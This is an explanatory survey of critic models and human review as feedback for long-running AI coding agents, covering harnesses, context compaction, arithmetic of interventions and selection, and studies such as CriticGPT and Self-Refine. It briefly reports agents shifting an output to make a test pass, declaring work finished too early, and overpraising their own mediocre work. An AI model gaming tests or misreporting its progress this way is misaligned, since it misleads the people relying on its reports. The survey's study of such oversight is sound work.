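# Critic models and human review as feedback for long-running AI agents

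## What long-running agents are and where feedback enters

A long-running agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, over many steps, to finish one task. The tools let it read and edit files, run programs or search the web. As of late 2026, such agents work for hours or days on one assignment, often in software, and their developers add feedback to keep them on course. This feedback comes from critics, which are models that judge the agent's plan, steps or results, and from human reviewers, who occasionally check the same things.

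In the simplest use of a critic, a model writes a reply, the critic points out a fault, and the model writes a better reply. It is not clear that this works as well on a task with a thousand steps, where each step depends on earlier ones and good steps do not always produce a good result. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the scale. It gave coding agents 108 tasks, each to build a browser game from a written specification. Depending on the agent, the median build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours and 692 to 1,067 tool calls. The longest needed 14,407 calls to the model.

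### The agent loop and the harness

Suppose a tennis club asks an agent to build a small web application for members to book courts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would follow, and other agents work in much the same way. Software around the model first assembles a prompt from the club's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a message, such as "the booking site is ready", instead of requesting another tool.

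Nothing in this basic loop checks whether the message is true. Bolin points out that the main product is often the code the agent leaves on the user's machine, rather than the message. Anyone who judges the work therefore has both the code and the agent's account of it to examine.

A run is one attempt at a task, including all its steps and tool results. Many papers call it a "trajectory" or "episode". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the run from the session, which is a continuous period of interaction with a user. The club's secretary may close the laptop in the evening and continue the same run in a new session in the morning.

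The software around the model is called the harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes that a harness must have a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what the model reads, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. The loop lets the system continue past its first answer. The control is needed to tell whether the agent did what it reports, so under this definition every harness includes some form of checking. *Harness Engineering* (2026) dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026, and other papers call the harness a "scaffold".

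*The Horizon Gap* reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. This complicates the evidence on critics, because a developer who adds a critic usually changes other parts of the harness too, and any of those changes may have caused the improvement.

### The context window and its two remedies

Every tool result stays in the prompt, so the prompt grows with each step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and covers both what the model reads and what it writes. Performance suffers well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which the model recalls the window's contents less accurately as the number of tokens grows.

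One remedy is compaction. When the prompt passes a certain length, the harness has the model summarise the history, discards the original and continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details, along with the five files the agent opened most recently. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares full compaction with a milder version, in which the harness deletes only old tool results, such as the text of a file, and the agent fetches them again if it needs them.

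The other remedy is to restart with a written handover. The agent records the state of the work in a file, and the harness starts a fresh copy of the model that reads this file first. Anthropic suggests that the file list the current status, the completed tasks, and the approaches that failed and why, so that the next session does not try them again. A restart can fix a problem that compaction does not. In Anthropic's long software builds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work early as the context window filled, and compaction alone did not help enough. With a later model, Opus 4.5, this largely stopped happening, and Anthropic removed the restarts.

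The two remedies overlap in practice. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026) is a request for "a handoff summary for another agent", and the harness then keeps the original request, the summary and the most recent step. Readability matters more to a reviewer than the choice of remedy. Codex's current form of compaction produces a partly encrypted record, which no person can inspect. A blogger at slhck.info (2026) came to prefer explicit handovers because it was impossible to see which assumptions had survived a built-in summary.

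In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost when a model compresses an agent's history. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run partway through, had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from there. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best one. This is a severe test, because a tenth of the history is not much and the agent got only as many further steps as the original run had needed, so a sound but slower continuation counted as a failure.

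The effect of a later interruption depended on where the work was stored. When the interruption came three quarters of the way through instead of one quarter, success on web research fell from 52.9% to 34.6%, while success on coding rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. Half-finished code survives in the files, whereas evidence from web pages exists only in the history. The tennis club's application would therefore be safe, but the reasons behind its design could be lost.

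Summaries can also distort the history by turning guesses into settled facts, as Chen, Chen and colleagues found. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), this happens because the agent cannot tell, after compaction, a plan it wrote itself from something a tool result established. A second compaction then works from the first summary and loses more. *You don't need long context* (2026) proposes that the harness keep the complete record outside the window and let the agent search it. A reviewer's comment from the first hour is part of the history too, so a summary can drop it.

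### Five points where feedback can enter

In the tennis club example, the earliest point for feedback is the plan. Before writing code, the agent lists the pages, the data to store and the order of work. If the list leaves out cancellations, one sentence of feedback is enough to correct it. The next point is before a single action, such as deleting the table of bookings to rebuild it. A check before the command runs can prevent damage that no later check can undo, but the reviewer may see only the command and not the two hours of work that led to it.

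A periodic check, after each feature or every hour, covers a longer stretch of work and can reveal that two parts of the application are inconsistent. When the agent claims to be finished, that claim needs its own check because agents make it too early. In one of Anthropic's builds, an application for making video games, the screens looked right but the game did not respond to any input. Feedback on the final result comes after the run is over, too late to steer it, but the club can use that feedback to decide whether to accept the application.

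A process critic judges unfinished work during a run, and an outcome critic, which many papers call a "verifier", judges a finished result. A critic that checks an agent's claim to be finished falls between the two, because rejecting the claim makes the result unfinished work again.

### Four questions for classifying feedback

Timing is only one way to sort these methods. Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, sort them by who gives the feedback: the agent itself, an outside model or tool, other agents, or people. They also record its form, mainly whether it is words or a number. For long runs, it also helps to ask what happens after the feedback. The table gives one case for each point in the tennis example.

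| When | Who gives it | In what form | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The club's secretary | Comment: members must be able to cancel | The agent revises the plan |
| Single action | A second model | Veto on deleting the bookings | The agent looks for another way |
| Periodic check | The same model, rereading its code | Comment on a confusing form | The agent revises the page |
| Claim of completion | A test that books one court twice | Score: pass or fail | The agent retries the feature |
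| Final result | A second model, comparing three complete attempts | Score for each attempt | The harness keeps the best one |

The table omits two consequences of feedback. A person or a critic can stop a run that is not making progress, and a developer can use the scores to train the model, which changes future runs but not the current one.

The source of feedback affects which flaws get caught. Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when its quality is plainly mediocre. A separate critic built on the same kind of model is also lenient at first, but it is easier to make strict. Tests are not lenient, but they cover only what their author thought of. Bai and colleagues compared games built by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two scored almost the same when tests checked their code against the specification (59.8 and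 59.4 out of 100), but in blind comparisons by human players, GPT-6 Astra had an expected win rate of 69% against an average opponent and Kimi K3 had 26%. Checks that never display the game made up 63.5% of Kimi K3's debugging, while GPT-6 Astra mostly built and ran the whole game. The results are consistent with the kind of checking having made the difference, but they don't prove it, because the two agents differ in many other ways.

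Feedback can take the form of a score, a comment, or a veto. A harness can use scores to rank attempts, but the agent can't learn from a score what to fix. A comment includes that information, though the agent may misread or ignore it. A veto works even on an agent that ignores advice, but it blocks good actions when the critic is wrong.

The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. An "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" learns to predict the reward that will follow. Errors in the prediction can then guide changes to the actor. A critic for language models is usually itself a language model that reads the work and judges it in words or scores, often without training on the task's rewards.

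### Single-answer quality and long-run coherence

Single-answer quality is how good one output is when judged by itself. Suppose the agent writes a function to reject overlapping court bookings, but the function also rejects a booking that starts at ten when the previous one ends at ten. A critic can find this failure of single-answer quality by reading only the function.

Long-run coherence means that an agent's many steps stay consistent with its goal, its earlier decisions and the facts. For example, the agent decides in the first hour to store all times in UTC, the international reference time. In the fourth hour, after a compaction that dropped this decision, it writes the reminder emails as if the stored times were local. In summer, a member in London who has booked a court for ten o'clock gets a reminder for nine. The storage code and the reminder code each look fine on their own,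 and a critic that sees only the reminder page has no evidence of the error. *StateHarness* (2026) describes the general problem in software projects, where a local change can affect other parts many steps later, while the agent's decisions and unfinished work are scattered across a growing run.

*Strained Coherence* (2026) defines a pattern in which a coding agent notes a conflict while reasoning and then takes an action that does not resolve it. The tennis agent, for example, might note that the stored times look like UTC, and then shift the time in one email by an hour to make a test pass. A process critic that can read the agent's reasoning could catch this, but an outcome critic that sees only the finished page could not.

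Run length does not explain every such failure. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found that coding agents reached nearly correct code and then spoiled it with further edits at a rate of about 10 to 11%, in both short and long runs. In these cases, feedback telling the agent to stop would have been more useful than another suggestion for improvement.

A run can also hold to its goal and still end in a poor product. Bai and colleagues sampled operations from the game builds and had a language model judge whether each still served the task. For the three agents in their published breakdown, between 96% and 100% of operations did. Kimi K3 reached 96.1%, even though players seldom preferred its games. This measure is narrower than coherence. It would count the faulty reminder page as on task, and the same study notes that in builds with large files, later edits tend to break earlier features.

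An agent can also depart from its plan without losing coherence. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues define coherence relative to a single *evolving* picture of the goal and the plan, and the game builds show why the picture has to evolve. On the largest tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but every operation still served the goal. Most of the departures were additions approved after the agent had written the plan. A critic that checked the late work against the original plan would still have objected to them.

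## The arithmetic of when feedback helps

If each step of a run succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the first 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. This effect, called compounding error, is the usual explanation of why long tasks are hard for agents.

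Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For an even chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A critic that removed nine in ten step errors would therefore allow runs ten times as long. But the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake.

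### Why real runs differ

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated web services, where each subtask builds on the state left by earlier ones. Multiplying the models' success rates on single subtasks predicts that they would complete 41% of the longest chains. They completed 74%, excluding two groups of tasks with doubtful grading. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which ignores some early slips. The rest probably arises because a model that succeeds on the first subtasks in a given service tends to succeed on the later ones. For example, an agent that always succeeds on 19 services out of 20 and always fails on the last averages 95% per step and also completes 95% of its 20-step chains. If its steps succeeded independently at the same average rate, it would complete 36%.

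Dependence can also make things worse. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the short tasks, from which they predicted it would complete 33% of the long ones, but it completed only 22%. They suspect it fell short because an agent with a wrong belief keeps acting on it. But their prediction treats a long task as four short ones, and the short tasks take a person up to five minutes while the long ones take 30 to 120, so the extra length alone could explain the shortfall.

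Sinha and colleagues have cleaner evidence that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They asked models to keep a running sum, gave them the numbers and the order in which to add them, and planted wrong sums in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected.

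It is also unclear how the risk of failure changes as a task gets longer. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. He withdrew this proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton's analysis found a declining rate for every model. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they work, because a mixture of safe and risky tasks produces the same pattern. The most relevant consequence for feedback is that little is known about high reliability. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for how long a task agents can complete with 99% success.

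Repair is what matters most for critics, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with a small model. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never repaired, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but they show how a critic could help a long run without preventing any mistakes, provided that someone notices mistakes early and the agent can act on the feedback.

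### Feedback during a run

A critic that interrupts a run may save it, but it may also spoil a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, who work at the AI company Writer, put the two effects into one formula. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without feedback. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those runs that succeed with feedback, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of otherwise successful runs that fail with it. Out of all runs, *p*·*r* change from failure to success and (1 − *p*)·*d* change from success to failure, so:

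change in success rate = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

Feedback helps when the first term is larger than the second. Adding *p*·*d* to both sides of *p*·*r* > (1 − *p*)·*d* gives *p*·(*r* + *d*) > *d*, and therefore:

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

If the recovery and disruption rates are equal, feedback helps only an agent that fails more than half the time. That threshold rises to 80% if the disruption rate is four times the recovery rate.

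Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the three quantities in a small pilot before turning on a critic. Their pilot used 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores. When the critic predicted failure, the harness undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The pilot gave *p* = 0.89, *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 0.82. The agent's failure rate was above the threshold, so the formula predicts a gain. Out of 1,000 runs, 890 would fail without the critic, and feedback would recover 107 of them. It would also disrupt 62 of the 110 runs that would otherwise succeed, leaving a net gain of 45 runs, or about 4.5 percentage points.

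The pilot measured a gain of 4.7 points, which closely matches the formula's result. The match isn't independent support for the formula, because all the rates came from the same runs and the difference is rounding. The counts are also small. The published percentages fit 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded without the critic. With the critic, 9 of those 16 failed and 16 of the others succeeded. If outcomes had changed only by chance, a split at least this favourable to the critic would occur about one time in nine. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

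Luck also affects the rates, because an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next with no critic involved. Comparing two runs will therefore show some "recoveries" and "disruptions" even if the feedback does nothing. In that case the two cancel out on average, and the threshold equals the agent's failure rate. The pilot's 0.82 and 0.89 are close, so some of the high disruption rate may be ordinary variation. A second set of runs without the critic would show how much of it is.

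If a better agent failed only 30% of the time, feedback with the same rates (*r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56) would lower its success rate by almost 36 points. In practice, a different agent would have different rates, because *r* and *d* depend on how the agent responds to a warning as well as on how often the critic is right.

False alarms compound over a long run, just as errors do. Suppose a critic wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps and checks 50 steps in a run. If its mistakes are independent, it will object at least once in about 64% of runs where every step is sound. These interruptions do little harm if the agent can consider an objection, reject it and carry on, but they may ruin the whole run if the agent abandons a correct approach at the first warning.

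### Selection after the run

Another option is to leave the agent alone until it has finished. The harness makes *N* complete attempts, and an outcome critic chooses one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, they all fail with probability (1 − *s*)ᴺ. At least one is good with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ, and if the critic then finds a good one with probability *q*:

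success rate = *q*·(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

With *s* = 0.3, four attempts have a 76% chance of including a good one. A critic with *q* = 0.8 raises success to 61%, about twice the rate of a single attempt. This takes four runs instead of one but doesn't disrupt any of them. In question-answering tests by Vasudev and colleagues, choosing perfectly between two attempts could have improved results more than perfectly aimed interruptions.

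Both parts of the formula tend to make selection look better than it is. First, attempts are not independent, because an agent fails some tasks every time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If attempts were independent, ten tries would produce a correct answer for 96% of problems. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

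The second problem is that *q* depends on the attempts as well as the critic. More attempts also mean more wrong ones that the critic may wrongly accept. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of good results and 10% of bad ones, and the harness submits one accepted result at random. If 30% of attempts are good, the accepted results consist of 27% of all attempts that are good and 7% that are bad. The success rate then can't exceed 27/34, or 79%, however many attempts the agent makes. If only 5% of attempts are good, the limit with the same critic is 32%. Selection is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where few attempts are good.

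*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found this kind of plateau in practice. The chance that at least one answer was correct kept rising with the number of samples, but the accuracy of answers picked by majority vote or by a trained scoring model stopped improving at around 100 samples.

Success rates also leave out the harm done by submitting something wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled code generation on the assumption that accepting a faulty program does ten times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. The best number of attempts was then zero for almost every model, so a user would have done better not to ask. The models are old, but the reasoning still applies wherever a wrong result that looks right does more harm than an admission of failure.

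Selection can also happen at every step instead of at the end. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system sampled answers from a model, counting each answer as a vote, until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is right with probability *p* and there is one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability *p*ᵏ/(*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). At 99% accuracy per vote, a lead of three gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%.

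The system completed the puzzle without an error, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each call to the model included only the information needed for one move, and two votes for the same move match exactly, so they are easy to count. When an agent designs a booking page for a tennis club, there may be fifty acceptable next steps, and possibly no two votes will agree.

### When actions cannot be undone

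The selection formula assumes that a failed attempt has no lasting side effects. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes how a harness meets this assumption in practice, by making *N* copies of the starting environment and running one attempt in each. *Planarian* (2026) notes that an agent exploring several plans must be able to branch and restore the machine's state, so that the side effects of an abandoned plan don't affect the next one.

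This is easy enough with a folder of code, but impossible with an email, a payment or a deleted file that has no backup. If the tennis club asks for five attempts at announcing new fees, and each one sends its message, the members receive five announcements. The critic can still pick the best one, but too late for the choice to help. Extra attempts make things worse here, because if each has a 5% chance of doing lasting harm, five independent attempts have a 23% chance of doing it at least once.

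An agent that retries after an interruption may repeat an action that had worked but was never confirmed. Wang and colleagues cite the UndoBench benchmark, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated outside effects in 53% of trials. A rollback that restores only the agent's files and memory doesn't undo the action's effects on the outside world.

*APIFlow-Bench* shows that allowing repeated attempts can hide how often a model fails. Its 19 models scored between 85% and 92% when at least one of five attempts had to succeed, but between 42% and 86% when all five did. The first measure suits an agent working on disposable copies, while the second is closer to what matters for an agent that acts on a live system and has to be right the first time.

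In some tasks, the agent can let a critic choose among drafts before it takes an irreversible action. For example, it can write five drafts of an announcement and send only the one the critic picks. This works only if the critic can judge the action from a draft. A payment may look correct as a draft even though the receiving account closed yesterday.

### Combining critics

A developer who distrusts one critic may add two more. Suppose each of three critics misses 20% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound work. If their errors are independent, the result depends on how many of them must object before the harness acts:

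| Rule | Faults missed | Sound work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any of three flags | 0.8% | 27% |
| At least two of three flag | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three flag | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If any flag counts, a fault gets through only when all three critics miss it, with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. But sound work passes only when all three approve it, with probability 0.9³, or 73%. Majority voting misses fewer faults and rejects less sound work than a single critic does.

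Most steps in a competent run are sound, so false alarms matter more than the table suggests. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps contain a fault. One critic catches 40 faults and raises 95 false alarms. If three critics check each step and a flag from any of them counts, they catch almost all 50 faults but raise 257 false alarms, so only one flag in six is justified. Requiring a majority catches about 45 faults with 27 false alarms. Acting on any single flag can make sense before an irreversible action, where a needless pause does little harm compared with a missed fault. A majority is the safer choice for comments during ordinary work, where each false alarm may disrupt a good run.

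These figures assume that the critics make mistakes independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, they miss 20% of faults and wrongly flag 10% of sound work under every rule, so the extra two add cost without improving accuracy. Even partial overlap can greatly raise the miss rate. Suppose half of each critic's misses are faults that none of them can detect, perhaps because the evidence lies outside what they read. The any-flag rule then misses 10.1% of faults instead of 0.8%, and adding more critics with the same blind spot can't bring the miss rate below 10%.

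Voting can even make errors worse. If a wrong result fools each critic 60% of the time, a majority of three independent votes accepts it 65% of the time, because voting amplifies whatever most critics tend to believe. Iyengar shows that, when choosing among many attempts, a majority vote lowers the share of accepted results that are correct exactly when it multiplies wrong acceptances by more than right ones. Real panels of model judges sometimes meet this condition, so a developer needs to know how often critics fail together as well as how often each one fails.

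### The value of a human check

A person may notice what every critic misses, but a person's time is expensive. A check pays for itself when:

(chance of a fault) × (catch rate) × (cost of the harm) > cost of the reviewer's time

Suppose the tennis club's agent is about to delete and rebuild the bookings table. There is a 2% chance that the command would destroy data the club needs, and repairing the damage would cost £500. If the secretary checks the command first, there is a 70% chance of catching such a problem. The check therefore saves an expected £7 (0.02 × 0.7 × £500), and it costs £1 if it takes two minutes of the secretary's time at £30 an hour. With these figures, a check breaks even when the chance of damage is about 1 in 350. Most of the thousand or so actions in a long build are far safer than that, and checking them all would take the secretary about 33 hours.

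The inequality leaves out some drawbacks of human review. The agent may sit idle overnight waiting for an answer, and a reviewer who rejects sound work disrupts a run just as a critic does. The catch rate varies with what the reviewer can see, and it may fall as requests pile up, a decline known as approval fatigue.

The value of a check also depends on what other checks are in place. If a critic has already stopped 80% of dangerous commands, the remaining chance of a fault is about 0.4%, and the secretary's check is worth £1.40 instead of £7. It is worth even less if the secretary and the critic miss the same faults.

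A critic can also make human review more valuable by selecting which steps people check. In the example of 1,000 steps, a reviewer who picks steps at random finds a fault in 5% of them, compared with 63% of the steps that at least two of three independent critics flag. Reviewing only the flagged steps therefore finds about twelve times as many faults per step, but the reviewer never sees the five faults that the critics miss.

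## Experiments on critiquing a single answer

Most early experiments on critics had them review one answer at a time, such as a summary or a short program. Researchers tested whether a critic's comments helped people find faults in the answer, and whether they helped a model fix its own work. Much of this research predates long-running agents, but it is still the baseline for them, because a critic that can't improve one answer is unlikely to improve a long series of connected steps.

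### Critics that help people find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Some summaries came from the model, some from people writing honestly, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Paid reviewers wrote down every criticism they could think of. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

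Reviewers found about 50% more flaws with the critic's help and needed little extra time. The increase could simply come from reviewers accepting bad suggestions, so the hidden flaws are a better test. Reviewers found those 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help.

The critic had to object even when a summary was perfect, so some of its criticisms were bound to be wrong. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid when reviewers had the critic's help, and 73% when they didn't. Reviewers wrote more criticisms with help. Valid ones rose from about 0.6 to 1.0 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4. The figures for assisted reviewers describe what they submitted after discarding some of the critic's suggestions. The unfiltered suggestions were worse, and raters found them helpful less often than criticisms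 written by people.

The models were also better at judging whether a summary was flawed, yes or no, than at writing criticisms of it, and Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that larger models were closing this gap. A critic asked for a score may therefore catch flaws that the same model would miss if asked for a comment. The task was also fairly easy for people. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that evaluating one summary takes about ten minutes.

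McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved on to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly on programs with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic sometimes missed it. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique they ranked highly.

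In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, raters preferred reviews that contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help to unaided reviews 60% of the time. The reviews written with help also covered the serious problems more completely. The paper describes the 60% as how often people with help "outperform" people without it. The figure is a preference rate, for which 50% would mean no difference, not a 60% increase in bugs found.

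McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again, and in 24% of cases rated it substantially lower because of the problem. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% appears to cover only answers the critic had flagged.

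People working alone invented bugs least often, followed by contractors working with CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues show the exact rates only in charts, but they call the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints "still quite high". They also found that longer critiques caught more real bugs but made more false claims. On difficult competition problems, the critic did not significantly help contractors choose between a program that passed its tests and one that failed.

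By late 2025, OpenAI was using a successor to CriticGPT, a code reviewer built into Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* and write that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment. Most earlier reviewers saw only the proposed change and perhaps some surrounding code. When OpenAI let GPT-5 search the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Giving a critic more evidence can thus improve both results, whereas having it write a longer critique catches more problems but raises more false alarms.

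OpenAI still chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. Programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments, and after 46% of its comments on code written entirely by Codex. OpenAI sells this product, so it has a stake in these results. A code change also shows only that someone acted on a comment, not that the comment was right.

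### Answering, criticising and revising

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) replaces human feedback with the model's own criticism. The same model writes an answer, criticises it, and writes a new answer after rereading the earlier versions and criticisms. The process stops when the model's criticism identifies nothing more to improve, or after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to *N* one by one, criticised it as slow, and replaced the loop with the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

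Across seven tasks, the loop improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average, and most of the gain came in the first rounds. Specific criticism worked best. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism, and 0 when it revised without criticism.

There was almost no gain in mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models struggled to find errors, since ChatGPT's criticism amounted to "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong.

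In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that several earlier successes in reasoning depended on such outside information. Some experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

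The formula for interventions during a run also applies here, with wrong answers in place of failed runs. Only 4.5% of GPT-4's answers were wrong before revision. Even if revision had corrected all of them, making 5% of the right answers wrong would have cancelled the gain.

Huang and colleagues also questioned one of Self-Refine's gains, on a task where the model had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words. The request for criticism explained the goal more fully than the original request. When they put the fuller explanation in the original request, a single attempt scored 81.8%, compared with the 67.0% Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Adding revision to the better request lowered the score to 75.1%. The objection is weaker for matters of taste, such as making a reply more engaging, because a revision there can't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

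### Whether the objection holds for reasoning models

The models in that dispute usually did little checking before answering. Reasoning models, which have since become standard, write out their reasoning at length before they answer and often correct themselves along the way. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support a weaker form of the objection for these newer models. An extra round of unguided revision often changes their accuracy only slightly, and it still changes some right answers to wrong ones.

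*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities, and graded the answers against checklists. Over five rounds of revision without guidance, the scores of commercial reasoning models changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. When the models were told which checklist items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose by almost 80 points to 98.4%, and most other large models passed 90%. This is a best case, because the feedback came from the grading checklist itself, but it shows the models could fix most faults once these were pointed out.

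Larger gains are possible on some tasks. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models, including some reasoning models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including two versions of Google's Gemini Pro. The table applies the formula to some of the second paper's results. The break-even column gives *d*/(*r* + *d*), the share of wrong first answers above which revision helps.

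| Model and task | Wrong at first | Wrong answers fixed (*r*) | Right answers spoiled (*d*) | Break-even | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 35.3% | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 20.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | +6.5 points |
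| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school maths | 7.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 8.5% | −0.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 65.8% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 63.0% | +1.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logic puzzles | 3.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | +3.0 points |

The first two rows are ordinary models and the other four are reasoning models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama 3.1 8B did, but it lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to fix. (Zhang also limited the length of its reasoning, which cut off about half of its first attempts, so it might do better with a higher limit.) On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro spoiled more than a quarter of its right answers but corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled, for a small net gain that was not statistically significant.

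Revision worked better on the logic puzzles because their answers are easy to check. Each puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a set of conditions, which a model can check one at a time. On these puzzles, none of the five models Stav and colleagues tested changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. Within a broad reasoning benchmark, revision also tended to help more on the subtasks that were easier to check. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and requests that pushed harder for a change lowered it more.

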